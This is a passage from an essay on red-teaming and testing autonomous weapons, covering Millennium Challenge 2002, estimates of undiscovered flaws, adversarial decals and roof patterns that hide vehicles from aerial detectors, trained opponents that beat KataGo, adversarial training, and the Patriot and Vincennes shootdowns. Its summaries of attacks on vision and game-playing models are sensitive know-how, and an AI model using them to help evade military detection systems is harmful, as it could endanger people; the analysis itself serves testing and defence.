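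DARPA also planned to vary how much the team was told about the system under test, to see how much this affected the results. The findings could help a commander decide what to do after an enemy captures a vehicle. The capture matters little if attackers with full technical details do barely better than attackers who have only watched the vehicle, but if they do ten times better, the commander may want to withdraw the other vehicles until engineers have changed the software.

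SABER was still paying for tools in early 2026, when BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). SABER concentrates on ground and air systems that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. That close to deployment, the patrol boat would already have its mast and gun. In 2016 the Defense Science Board asked for red teams from the first evaluation of a concept. SABER will not meet that request unless programmes use its methods earlier.

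### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known case of a red team defeating its sponsor is Millennium Challenge 2002, a U.S. military exercise that did not involve autonomous weapons. Congress ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million and combined more than 13,500 service members with simulated forces in a fictional Gulf war set in 2007. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it was meant to test whether a joint force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for winning wars quickly with better information.

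Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructed the exercise from the official report and interviews with most of the senior officers. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a red team of 90 against a blue team of 350. Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended by demanding surrender. Van Riper assumed an attack would follow and struck first. He fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying, radio-silent aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives rushed the fleet. His attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in what he remembered as five or ten minutes.

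General Buck Kernan, who ran Joint Forces Command, had real troops waiting for an assault landing and could use the transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so he told the exercise's controllers to refloat the ships. That was defensible because war games often restart after a disaster and the blue team used what it had learned to fend off later attacks. The restrictions that followed did more harm. The controllers forbade the red team to shoot at blue's troop transports, ordered it to leave its air defences in the open and refused its request to use chemical weapons.

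Van Riper set out his complaints in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He wrote that from 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to the officer acting as red's chief of staff. A week later the controllers had the red team script a surrender on two of four disputed islands, because blue could not gather enough force to attack all four. Blue also failed to find the red commander in the simulation, so the controllers supplied his location every day until blue's special forces killed him on the planned date.

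At a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan denied that his command had fixed the result and said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an ordinary exercise. Discussing the sinking, he said that the real ships taking part had to keep to peacetime sea lanes near the American coast, and the simulator moved their virtual counterparts to match. The fleet therefore lay within sight of the enemy's shore, when it would normally have stayed over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems, which had begun attacking commercial traffic in the model.

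If Kernan was right, part of the red team's victory came from faults in the simulator. Van Riper's report deals with a different fault, which prevented blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits from the air-launched missiles and found that blue would have lost only one fewer ship. Nobody recalculated the losses to correct for the fleet's position or its missing defences. The controllers could have moved the ships over the horizon, repaired the model and let Van Riper attack again. Kernan told reporters he would have preferred to rerun experiments in simulation, but the live troops' schedule left no time.

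The self-defence fault deserves more attention than it got. Kernan said the real systems would never attack commercial traffic, and because the ships of 2002 were crewed, that was a fair reason to blame the model. If an autonomous weapon attacked commercial traffic in a simulation, testers would have to find out whether the model or the weapon was at fault before they switched anything off.

Officers insisted for weeks that nobody had rigged Millennium Challenge. However, the command's final report concedes, in a passage that Zenko quotes, that the controllers eventually limited the red team's freedom "to the point where the end state was scripted". The exercise is poor evidence that speedboats could sink a carrier group in 2002, but much better evidence that a sponsor with a fixed timetable will restrict a red team that gets in the way.

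### What a clean report means

Suppose a red team spends two weeks attacking the patrol boat and finds no serious flaw. To interpret this, the navy needs to know how often such a team misses one. Its engineers can plant ten known flaws in a copy of the software and see how many the team finds. If it finds four, it misses about 60% of flaws like those. Suppose the navy had thought it an even chance that the boat contained one serious flaw. After the clean report, the chance is:

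(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

If a team found nine of the ten planted flaws, the chance would fall to about 9%. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because engineers can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about.

The navy also needs to know what conditions the red team worked under. If the team had only two weeks and an instruction manual, the navy learns little about what an enemy could do after capturing a boat and spending a year taking it apart. If somebody ruled out the speedboat race as unfair, that should be on the first page of the report.

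#### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

When red teams do find flaws, the navy can use two of them to estimate how many remain. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. Team A finds 20 flaws and Team B, working separately, finds 15. Five flaws are on both lists. Team B therefore found a quarter of the flaws on Team A's list. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the boat, then its 15 are a quarter of the total:

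estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so about 30 of the estimated 60 remain. The estimate is rough because it depends on so few shared flaws. With three shared flaws instead of five, the estimated total would have been 100, and with eight it would have been about 38.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy for a given team to find. Real flaws differ, and this makes the estimate too low. Suppose the boat really has 120 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 100 are hard. Team A finds 60% of the easy ones and 8% of the hard ones, while Team B finds 50% and 5%. On average, the result would be:

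| Flaws | Number in the boat | Found by Team A | Found by Team B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Hard | 100 | 8 | 5 | 0.4 |
| All | 120 | 20 | 15 | 6.4 |

The formula now gives 20 × 15 / 6.4, or about 47 flaws. The teams have found about 29 different ones, so the navy would believe 18 remained when 91 actually did. Nearly all the shared flaws are easy ones. Team B found 32% of the flaws on Team A's list but only 12.5% of all the flaws in the boat, so the overlap makes it look far more thorough than it was.

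Two teams with the same training will have a similar effect, because they will tend to look in the same places. The estimate can also be far too high if Team A attacks only the radio links and Team B only the cameras, because their lists will hardly overlap. The navy should let both teams attack everything and keep them from comparing notes. Even then, it should treat 60 as a rough minimum. The navy also can't tell from the total which flaws are dangerous.

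### Objections and replies

Red teams come from the same armed forces as the people they test, and critics object that they will imagine an enemy who thinks as they do, an error analysts call mirror-imaging. In his report, Van Riper accuses the controllers of Millennium Challenge of mirror-imaging. They assumed that once blue had destroyed red's communications centres, red officers would turn to mobile and satellite phones, which blue could intercept. The red team had planned to send its most sensitive messages by courier and to signal aircraft with flashing lights from control towers instead of by radio. The controllers gave up their assumption only after detailed briefings.

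Sponsors can reduce mirror-imaging, in which a red team assumes that the enemy thinks as it does, by recruiting regional specialists and people from outside the armed forces. A team can also find real flaws without predicting what the enemy will do, because an attack that works exposes a flaw in the weapon whoever thought of it. But when a team finds nothing, mirror-imaging may well be the reason. An accusation of mirror-imaging can also become an excuse for rejecting a result. According to Zenko, when Van Riper protested about the new restrictions, Kernan told him that he was playing out of character and that the real enemy would never have acted as he had.

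The sponsor pays the red team, sets the rules and often judges the result. In a 2001 exercise, Zenko writes, the controllers ruled that blue had destroyed all 21 of red's buried missiles, though the blue commander never knew where they were. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. In the 2002 exercise, the red team had to justify in detail every capability it wanted, while blue fired 117 interceptors at ballistic missiles. By Van Riper's count, blue could have owned at most 50 interceptors in 2007, and only if they had arrived a year early.

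The usual remedy is to have the team report to somebody who does not own the programme. This helps, but the programme still controls access to the weapon, and a team without access will miss a lot. An independent team can also still be biased. Zenko notes that Van Riper already thought the concepts were dangerous and set out to win to show it. His bias would have mattered less if the controllers had let others repeat his attack on a corrected model, because they could then have checked the result without trusting him.

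A list of a weapon's flaws would help an enemy, so there are good reasons to classify it, but classification also hides the flaws from other programmes that may share them. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and never received a response. A researcher asked for its release in 2013, and five agencies took eleven years to declassify part of it, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Governments can partly avoid this problem by sharing the type of flaw while keeping the method of attack classified. The makers of other unmanned boats could then learn that the patrol boat relies too much on its radar when the sun is low, without learning how the team deceived the radar.

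Leaders may also read a finding and do nothing about it. The Spokesman-Review noted that the official report on Millennium Challenge called the loss of an entire carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". By contrast, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who led the blue team that lost the fleet, called the exercise a "watershed" and by his own estimate set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands. So that the response does not depend on one general's character, an armed force can require the programme to answer each finding in writing and either repair the flaw, restrict where the weapon may go or name the official who accepts the risk. It can then have the red team try the same attack again.

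## Experiments in which attackers search for a system's weaknesses

When a red team repeats an old attack on a repaired weapon, it learns whether the repair stopped that attack, but not whether a slightly different one would work. Researchers have studied this question using a computer that tries an attack, measures how close the attack came to succeeding, adjusts it and tries again, often thousands of times. The experiments below targeted programs that recognise objects in images, play games or do other narrow tasks. None targeted a fielded weapon, but many autonomous weapons depend on similar learned software.

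### How a small change can alter an answer

A classifier is software that gives an input a label, such as "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier mislabel it. The alteration may be too slight for a person to notice.

Such small changes can work because an image contains a great many numbers. Take a very simple classifier that multiplies each of an image's 100,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and answers "truck" if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain photograph of a truck scores +2. Changing one value by 0.004, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, moves the score by only 0.00004. But an attacker who knows the weights can change every value in the direction that lowers the score, and then the changes add up:

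100,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 4

The score falls from +2 to −2, and the classifier no longer labels the photograph "truck". Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.013, because most of the changes cancel out. Testers could add such noise to a million copies of the photograph and never see the failure. A neural network is more complicated, but it also reduces to sums of this kind as long as the change switches no neurons on or off.

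Outdoors, an attacker can usually change only the scene, not the camera's pixels. For example, he might put a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof. The pattern covers a small part of the image but can alter that part as much as printing ink allows. It has to work at many distances and angles, in changing light, on a vehicle that may be moving.

### From stored images to vehicles outdoors

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how much these requirements weaken an attack. They designed decals with full access to two recognition models and tested them on computer-generated aerial views. One comparison used 24 overhead views that a model had handled correctly. Printable decals designed separately for each view defeated the model in all 24, but an enemy could not use them without knowing the exact picture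 in advance. A single decal designed for every vehicle and view defeated the model in ten. This decal did little more than hide what it covered. Outside its own edges, it removed only 3% of the pixels that the model had marked as vehicle, compared with 26% for the separate decals.

Distance and angle mattered even more. With the camera nearly overhead, the general decal succeeded in 69% of views from 19 to 30 metres up but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera's view was more than 60 degrees off the vertical.

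Some of the apparent success had nothing to do with the decal's design. Against one detector (software that draws a box around each vehicle), the decal succeeded 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a control decal of the same size. Across four detectors, the designed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate. A tester who reported only the 5.3% would overstate the attacker's skill, because almost any marking on the roof would have done nearly as well.

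The physical test by Shrestha's team was inconclusive. The team printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated a drone's height. None of the 21 comparable attempts succeeded. That supports a success rate below 13.3%, but the simulated rate was 12.1%, so the decal could work as well as in simulation or not at all. The 21 attempts also came from only seven poses, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent trials. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a clear answer would take about 100.

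Attackers have done better in tests with full-size cars. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare results on stored images with field measurements that Du and colleagues published in 2022. The attacker knew everything about the detector. On stored images, patterns laid around a car cut the detector's confidence by 86% on average, and a pattern on the roof cut it by 73%. On a real street, seen from about 40 metres up, roof patterns worked better. They cut confidence by 66% to 80%, even when some of the cars were moving, while patterns on the ground cut it by 25% to 57%. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof pattern stays in the same place on the car, whereas a ground pattern depends on a precise position that is hard to keep outdoors.

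The field tests used three cars and one detector, so they show that such an attack can work outdoors but not how often it would work against another system. The reversal matters more for testers, because a team that ranked the attacks by their results on stored images would have prepared for the one that was weaker outdoors.

An attack may also fail simply because the attacker did poor work. In one of Shrestha's experiments, a decal designed against a particular network succeeded 0.5% of the time, barely more often than an ordinary decal, so the network looked immune. The researchers then found that their search for a design had gone wrong, and after they fixed it, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

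### An opponent trained to beat a Go program

The clearest demonstration of what a trained attacker can find comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, had learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. An untrained program would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so they started the new program against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

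Training the researchers' first opponent took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

By the usual formula, the repaired KataGo's 1,000 games without a loss to the old opponent support the claim that it loses to that opponent less than about once in 330 games. This result did not carry over to a new opponent, which the researchers then trained against the repaired program. The new opponent won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. The researchers judged the unrepaired version at that second setting to be much stronger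 than the best human players, and the new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it.

More search helped KataGo, but it lost 72% of 50 games even when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

Amateurs could beat the new opponent at Go, but it drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. A weapon with a similar fault could show high confidence until just before it failed, leaving an operator watching that figure almost no time to step in.

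KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw. Strong players probably had little reason to try moves that looked bad. Military testers may miss flaws for the same reason if they ask only competent crews to play the enemy competently.

### Training against attacks

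The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks, add them to the training data with the correct answers, and retrain the software. This makes similar attacks less likely to work, but does not guarantee protection against other kinds.

KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022, and the program soon stopped losing to the ring-building opponent. The researchers gave that opponent more training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the retrained program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each time with newly trained opponents:

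| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions, until December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, against another opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| Further practice, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against another opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
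| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates depend heavily on how far the defending program looks ahead. The opponent in the fourth row won 81% of its games, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions. The opponent in the second row won 65%, but 27% when the defender examined 65,536 positions, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The defences made the program harder to beat, but none of them worked against every new opponent.

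Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the retrained programs had to learn them almost one by one. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. For a weapons programme, this is an argument for spending money on finding attacks, since retraining against them costs less.

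Later experiments have found similar behaviour in other tasks. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut the original attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained attacker then succeeded mostly by exploiting a different weak point.

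*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an opponent that takes away some of a program's possible moves, roughly as an enemy might by blocking a road. The paper uses a family of simplified poker games, which are tiny compared with a battlefield, but the advantage of choosing which moves to remove grew with the size of the game. Targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Longer training did not restore the programs' performance.

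Testers may be able to find weaknesses without training a new opponent each time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method that searches directly for situations in which game-playing programs of any internal design do badly. This could help testers build a large collection of attacks, though an enemy may not be able to create all of these situations.

Adversarial training can also make software worse at its ordinary job. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a version of it for aerial detectors, tested with printed patterns on car roofs. The scores are the detector's average confidence that a car is there, on a scale from 0 to 1:

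| Conditions | Ordinary detector, plain car | Ordinary detector, patterned car | Trained detector, plain car | Trained detector, patterned car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp images | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

In sharp images, the trained detector did better on plain cars than the ordinary detector. In blurred images, its confidence in plain cars was much lower than the ordinary detector's. A drone's camera often produces blurred images, so a buyer who checked only the results for sharp images would miss this drawback. The patterns in this physical test also came from earlier attacks and were not designed against the trained detector. Given the Go results, the figure of 0.75 cannot be assumed to hold against patterns designed for that detector.

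### Proofs against a limited attack

Certified robustness replaces the attacker's search with a proof that a particular image will keep its label under any change within a set limit. Verification tools attempt similar proofs for tiny changes to a photograph, but developers can also allow larger changes, such as any one patch up to a given size. The proof then covers every pattern an attacker could print within that limit, including patterns nobody has thought of.

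Voting is one way to get such a proof. The software divides an image into 100 strips and classifies each strip separately, and the label with the most votes wins. If the largest permitted patch can touch 12 strips, an attacker can at worst turn 12 votes for "truck" into votes for "bus". A lead of 65 to 35 would shrink to 53 to 47, so the patch can't change the answer. A lead of 60 to 40 could become 48 to 52, so the software can't certify the answer, although "truck" may well be correct.

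Because each vote uses only a narrow strip of the vehicle, the software makes more mistakes on ordinary images than it would if it used the whole picture. If a truck is half hidden under a tree, the vote may be too close to certify. If the weapon then holds fire, it will miss real targets, and if it fires anyway, it does so without the protection of a certificate.

Like other proofs, the guarantee holds only within its stated limit, so it does not cover an enemy who uses two patches or a larger one. The software can also certify a wrong answer, for example when it classifies a bus as a truck by 80 votes to 20.

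### What a real enemy can know and do

People who doubt that we can learn much about war from these experiments point out that a real enemy has less access to the software, less time and less feedback than a researcher, and that weapons often carry several sensors. The experiments test some of these objections better than others.

Attackers do better when they have access to the system they are targeting. When the opponent that Wang's team had trained played two other strong Go programs without further training, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games. In the decal experiments, a pattern designed against one network raised that network's failure rate by 15.2 percentage points compared with an ordinary decal, but raised a closely related network's by only 3.2 points.

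But only the first attacker to find a weakness needs much access to the system. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the ring attack by studying the opponent's games. Playing by hand, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program run by somebody else, and he also beat one of the other two programs. An enemy who captures one weapon, or finds that its maker used a freely available detector, could search for a flaw in the laboratory and then teach soldiers a simple way to exploit it.

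Time is less of an obstacle for a state. The ring-building opponent took about 2,223 days of computation on one V100, a type of data-centre processor. If the work divides evenly, 100 such processors would finish in just over three weeks. This assumes that the attacker can run the software as often as he likes. An enemy who can only watch weapons in action may see a few dozen attacks a day, and when one misses he may not know why. The Go and decal experiments provide little evidence of how well such an enemy could find weaknesses. DARPA plans to vary how much the red team knows in its SABER programme, which could provide better evidence.

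An enemy who suspects a weakness may be able to exploit it by choosing where to fight, without optimising an attack. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a weapon validated only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics, even if its training included tropical scenes.

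The argument about sensors is plausible, since ink that misleads a colour camera may have no effect on a thermal one, but the decal and roof-pattern experiments did not test it because they used only ordinary camera images. A second sensor can also help the attacker, depending on how the weapon combines the two. Suppose a disguise hides a truck from the colour camera 40% of the time and from the thermal camera 10% of the time, independently. If the weapon fires when either camera detects the truck, the disguise works 4% of the time. If both cameras must detect it, the disguise works 46% of the time, because fooling either one is enough.

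By contrast, requiring agreement makes it harder for an enemy to get the weapon to attack something harmless, since he must fool both cameras. Such an attack would be a high-regret failure, whereas a hidden truck is usually a missed target. The aerial experiments mostly concern hiding. In one variant, Shrestha's team designed a decal to push every part of the image away from its correct label, and the share of background that the software marked as vehicle rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. This increase falls far short of making a weapon fire on a bus, which the team was not trying to do.

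## Live trials, accidents and combat

Automated weapons have hit the wrong targets in war even without the deliberate deception used in the attack experiments. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and the system can engage them largely automatically under a crew's supervision.

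### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It appeared on a Patriot battery's screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters, heading directly at the battery. The crew launched an interceptor in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

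Two days later, a US F-16 pilot who thought a Patriot radar had targeted him fired a missile at it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that, in his last e-mail home, White had named American Patriots among his top concerns.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a failed transponder for the loss of the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a British board of inquiry listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. Testers could have examined most of these factors before the war.

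The trouble began with how Patriot's computer classified targets. It recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other signs. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Testers could have exposed the problem without any flights by running recorded tracks of returning aircraft through the software and counting how many it labelled as missiles. Testing a tighter rule on tracks of real missiles would have shown how many it missed.

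*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, quotes Scharre as saying that operational testing had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault, and the Army did not include it in operators' training.

A working transponder would still have saved the Tornado. In the identification friend or foe system, a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The Patriot battery could request an encrypted code, called Mode 4, although nobody had loaded the unencrypted Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment passed a ground check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit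 warning. Engineers could have found the missing warning in a bench test by cutting power to each part in turn and watching the cockpit display.

The computer treated the transponder's silence as one sign of a hostile missile, and the interrogation that might have corrected the mistake depended on the same transponder. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, wrote that many training exercises had already shown Mode 4 performing poorly. The board remained "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

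That left the crew, who had about a minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence reports that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' other skills had deteriorated because they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years.

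A red team could have tested the crews cheaply by sending friendly aircraft with their transponders off home past a battery, in an exercise with no live missiles, and counting how many crews tried to fire. Exercises in which every missile symbol stands for a real missile can't reveal whether crews would fire on friendly aircraft, because a crew that always fires gets a perfect score.

The battery was also working "autonomously", which the British board used to mean without a direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise the Tornado. The board thought that the lack of equipment might also explain the missing Mode 1 codes. Test ranges usually have all their equipment, so testers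 would have had to disconnect some of it deliberately to reveal these problems.

#### The F/A-18

The chain of events behind White's death is less certain. According to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story, two batteries each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. The centre ordered the battery under threat to launch status, and two interceptors were launched. Investigators found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not explain in their public summary why both batteries had misidentified the aircraft.

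According to Ding, a likely reason is that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, known as ghost tracks. Two reports of a missile would then have looked like confirmation, although interference between the radars could have caused both. A trial with one battery could not produce this fault. Testers needed several batteries side by side with an aircraft overhead, or a simulator whose builders had thought to include the interference. Ding considers this the one part of the Patriot story that developers would have found hard to foresee.

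#### How rare the failures were

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties during the war's 30 days and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. To support a claim that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights past Patriot batteries without a wrongful engagement. Measured another way, the system did much worse. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friends. (Ding puts the figure at 25% by counting three of 12, but in one of those three the F-16 did the shooting.)

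Both figures are correct, and they differ because of the mix of targets. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft, only about 0.2% of its engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

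A few trials in which an aircraft descended towards the battery with its transponder silent could have revealed the faults behind the Tornado's loss, so testers did not need 60,000 flights to find them. But testing and exercises had already revealed two of the main faults, and more testing would have helped only if somebody had also had the power and the money to act on the results.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

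On 3 July 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner from the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied accurate data. Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them as an attacking fighter would. They decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on their radar.

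Aegis measured altitude correctly, but its display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a test of measurement accuracy would have missed the problem. In combat, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the difference in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had served on ships with earlier versions of the system. He told Ding that he had argued for an indicator of climb or descent until he was screaming at his boss.

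Testers might have discovered how much it mattered by putting crews under realistic pressure. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Aegis tests had not done so. Threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft left the range shortly before each threat appeared, so crews could work out what was coming and roughly when.

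One later reconstruction suggests that Aegis contributed to the error. The system may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which was descending. If so, Aegis would still have passed a test of each measurement, because the fault was in how it assigned track numbers.

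### Three explanations and what they imply for testing

Normal-accident theory holds that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually fail. Complex means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled means that each event follows the last so quickly that people have little time to step in. Scharre (2016) applies the theory to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* and concludes that design, testing and training can make accidents rarer but can't eliminate them.

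Armed forces should therefore also limit the harm an accident can do. Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could cause before a person can correct it. Suppose a faulty weapon carries 20 missiles and fires one every ten seconds. If a supervisor needs a minute to notice the fault and stop the weapon, it will fire about six. If nobody is supervising, it may fire all 20. If a person has to approve each shot, that person can refuse the first, or at least the second.

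The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, but they had only a minute and little to go on except the system's own classification. Scharre's argument therefore holds better for limiting the size of an accident than for preventing one, though limiting it to one wrongful shot instead of 20 still matters a great deal.

The theory is too vague to guide testing. Scharre writes that failure is inevitable "over a long enough time horizon", but an official can't tell from this whether to expect it next week or in 200 years. Testing can make the difference between the two, even if it can never reduce the risk to zero.

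High-reliability theory draws on organisations that run dangerous equipment with few accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Its supporters attribute this record to habits such as listening to experienced operators whatever their rank and learning from small failures. They value testing most when it continues with real crews after a weapon enters service and the results change how those crews train.

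Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference to the Patriot accidents, because they had so little time and information. The British inquiry's findings suggest otherwise, at least for the Tornado, since it found that a short delay would probably have prevented that accident. A crew that had practised on false alarms might have waited. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them, so training alone could not have removed the dilemma. It is also unclear how far the Navy's peacetime record applies to combat. Safety did not have to compete with other priorities in many of the operations these researchers studied, but it does when a battery is under missile attack.

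Ding's own explanation starts earlier, with how armed forces buy software. In the traditional "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the software, and soldiers try it near the end. By then, he argues, it is usually too late and too expensive to change the basic design. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage. On this view, testing with real operators during the design is worth far more than adding tests at the end, which has little value because testers will mostly find faults that are too expensive to fix.

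In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. A timing error in the software had grown during long, continuous operation until the system could no longer track missiles precisely. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Asking a few crews how they used the system could have shown that this assumption was wrong.

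The US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's crew had lost track of who controlled the ship through its touch-screen steering system. When the Navy modernised the system, it did not consult its own experts on how people use equipment. In a Navy survey after the accident, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding cites the planning software for the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 as a success. An Air Force team called Kessel Run had built it in repeated cycles with its users, and when the number of flights overloaded it, the team fixed it within 12 hours. He concedes that this was a single mission, and a failure would have done less immediate harm than a weapon's would. A scheduling program that breaks down delays a flight or leaves it without a tanker to refuel from, whereas a Patriot that misclassifies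 an aircraft may kill the aircraft's crew.

A larger gap in his comparison is that all three of his cases are accidents. He found the waterfall method behind each, but military software typically follows that method, so the systems that never killed anyone probably used it too. To show that it causes accidents, he would need to compare accident rates under both methods. The evidence is stronger for his narrower point, that people inside a programme often know about a dangerous flaw long before the accident. This was true of Patriot's classification criteria, its identification equipment and the timing error at Dhahran, although ghost tracks fit normal-accident theory better.

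The theories conflict less over testing than their supporters suggest, because a programme can test early with real users, drill its crews on false alarms and also limit how many missiles a faulty weapon can fire. The theories do conflict over what a clean test record justifies. If Scharre is right, an armed force should keep the limit on missiles however good the record is, but someone who blames accidents entirely on bad purchasing could argue for relaxing it once purchasing improves.

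### Uncrewed boats off California

Live trials still uncover faults that nobody planned to look for. In 2025 the US Navy had three mishaps in three months while testing uncrewed boats off California.

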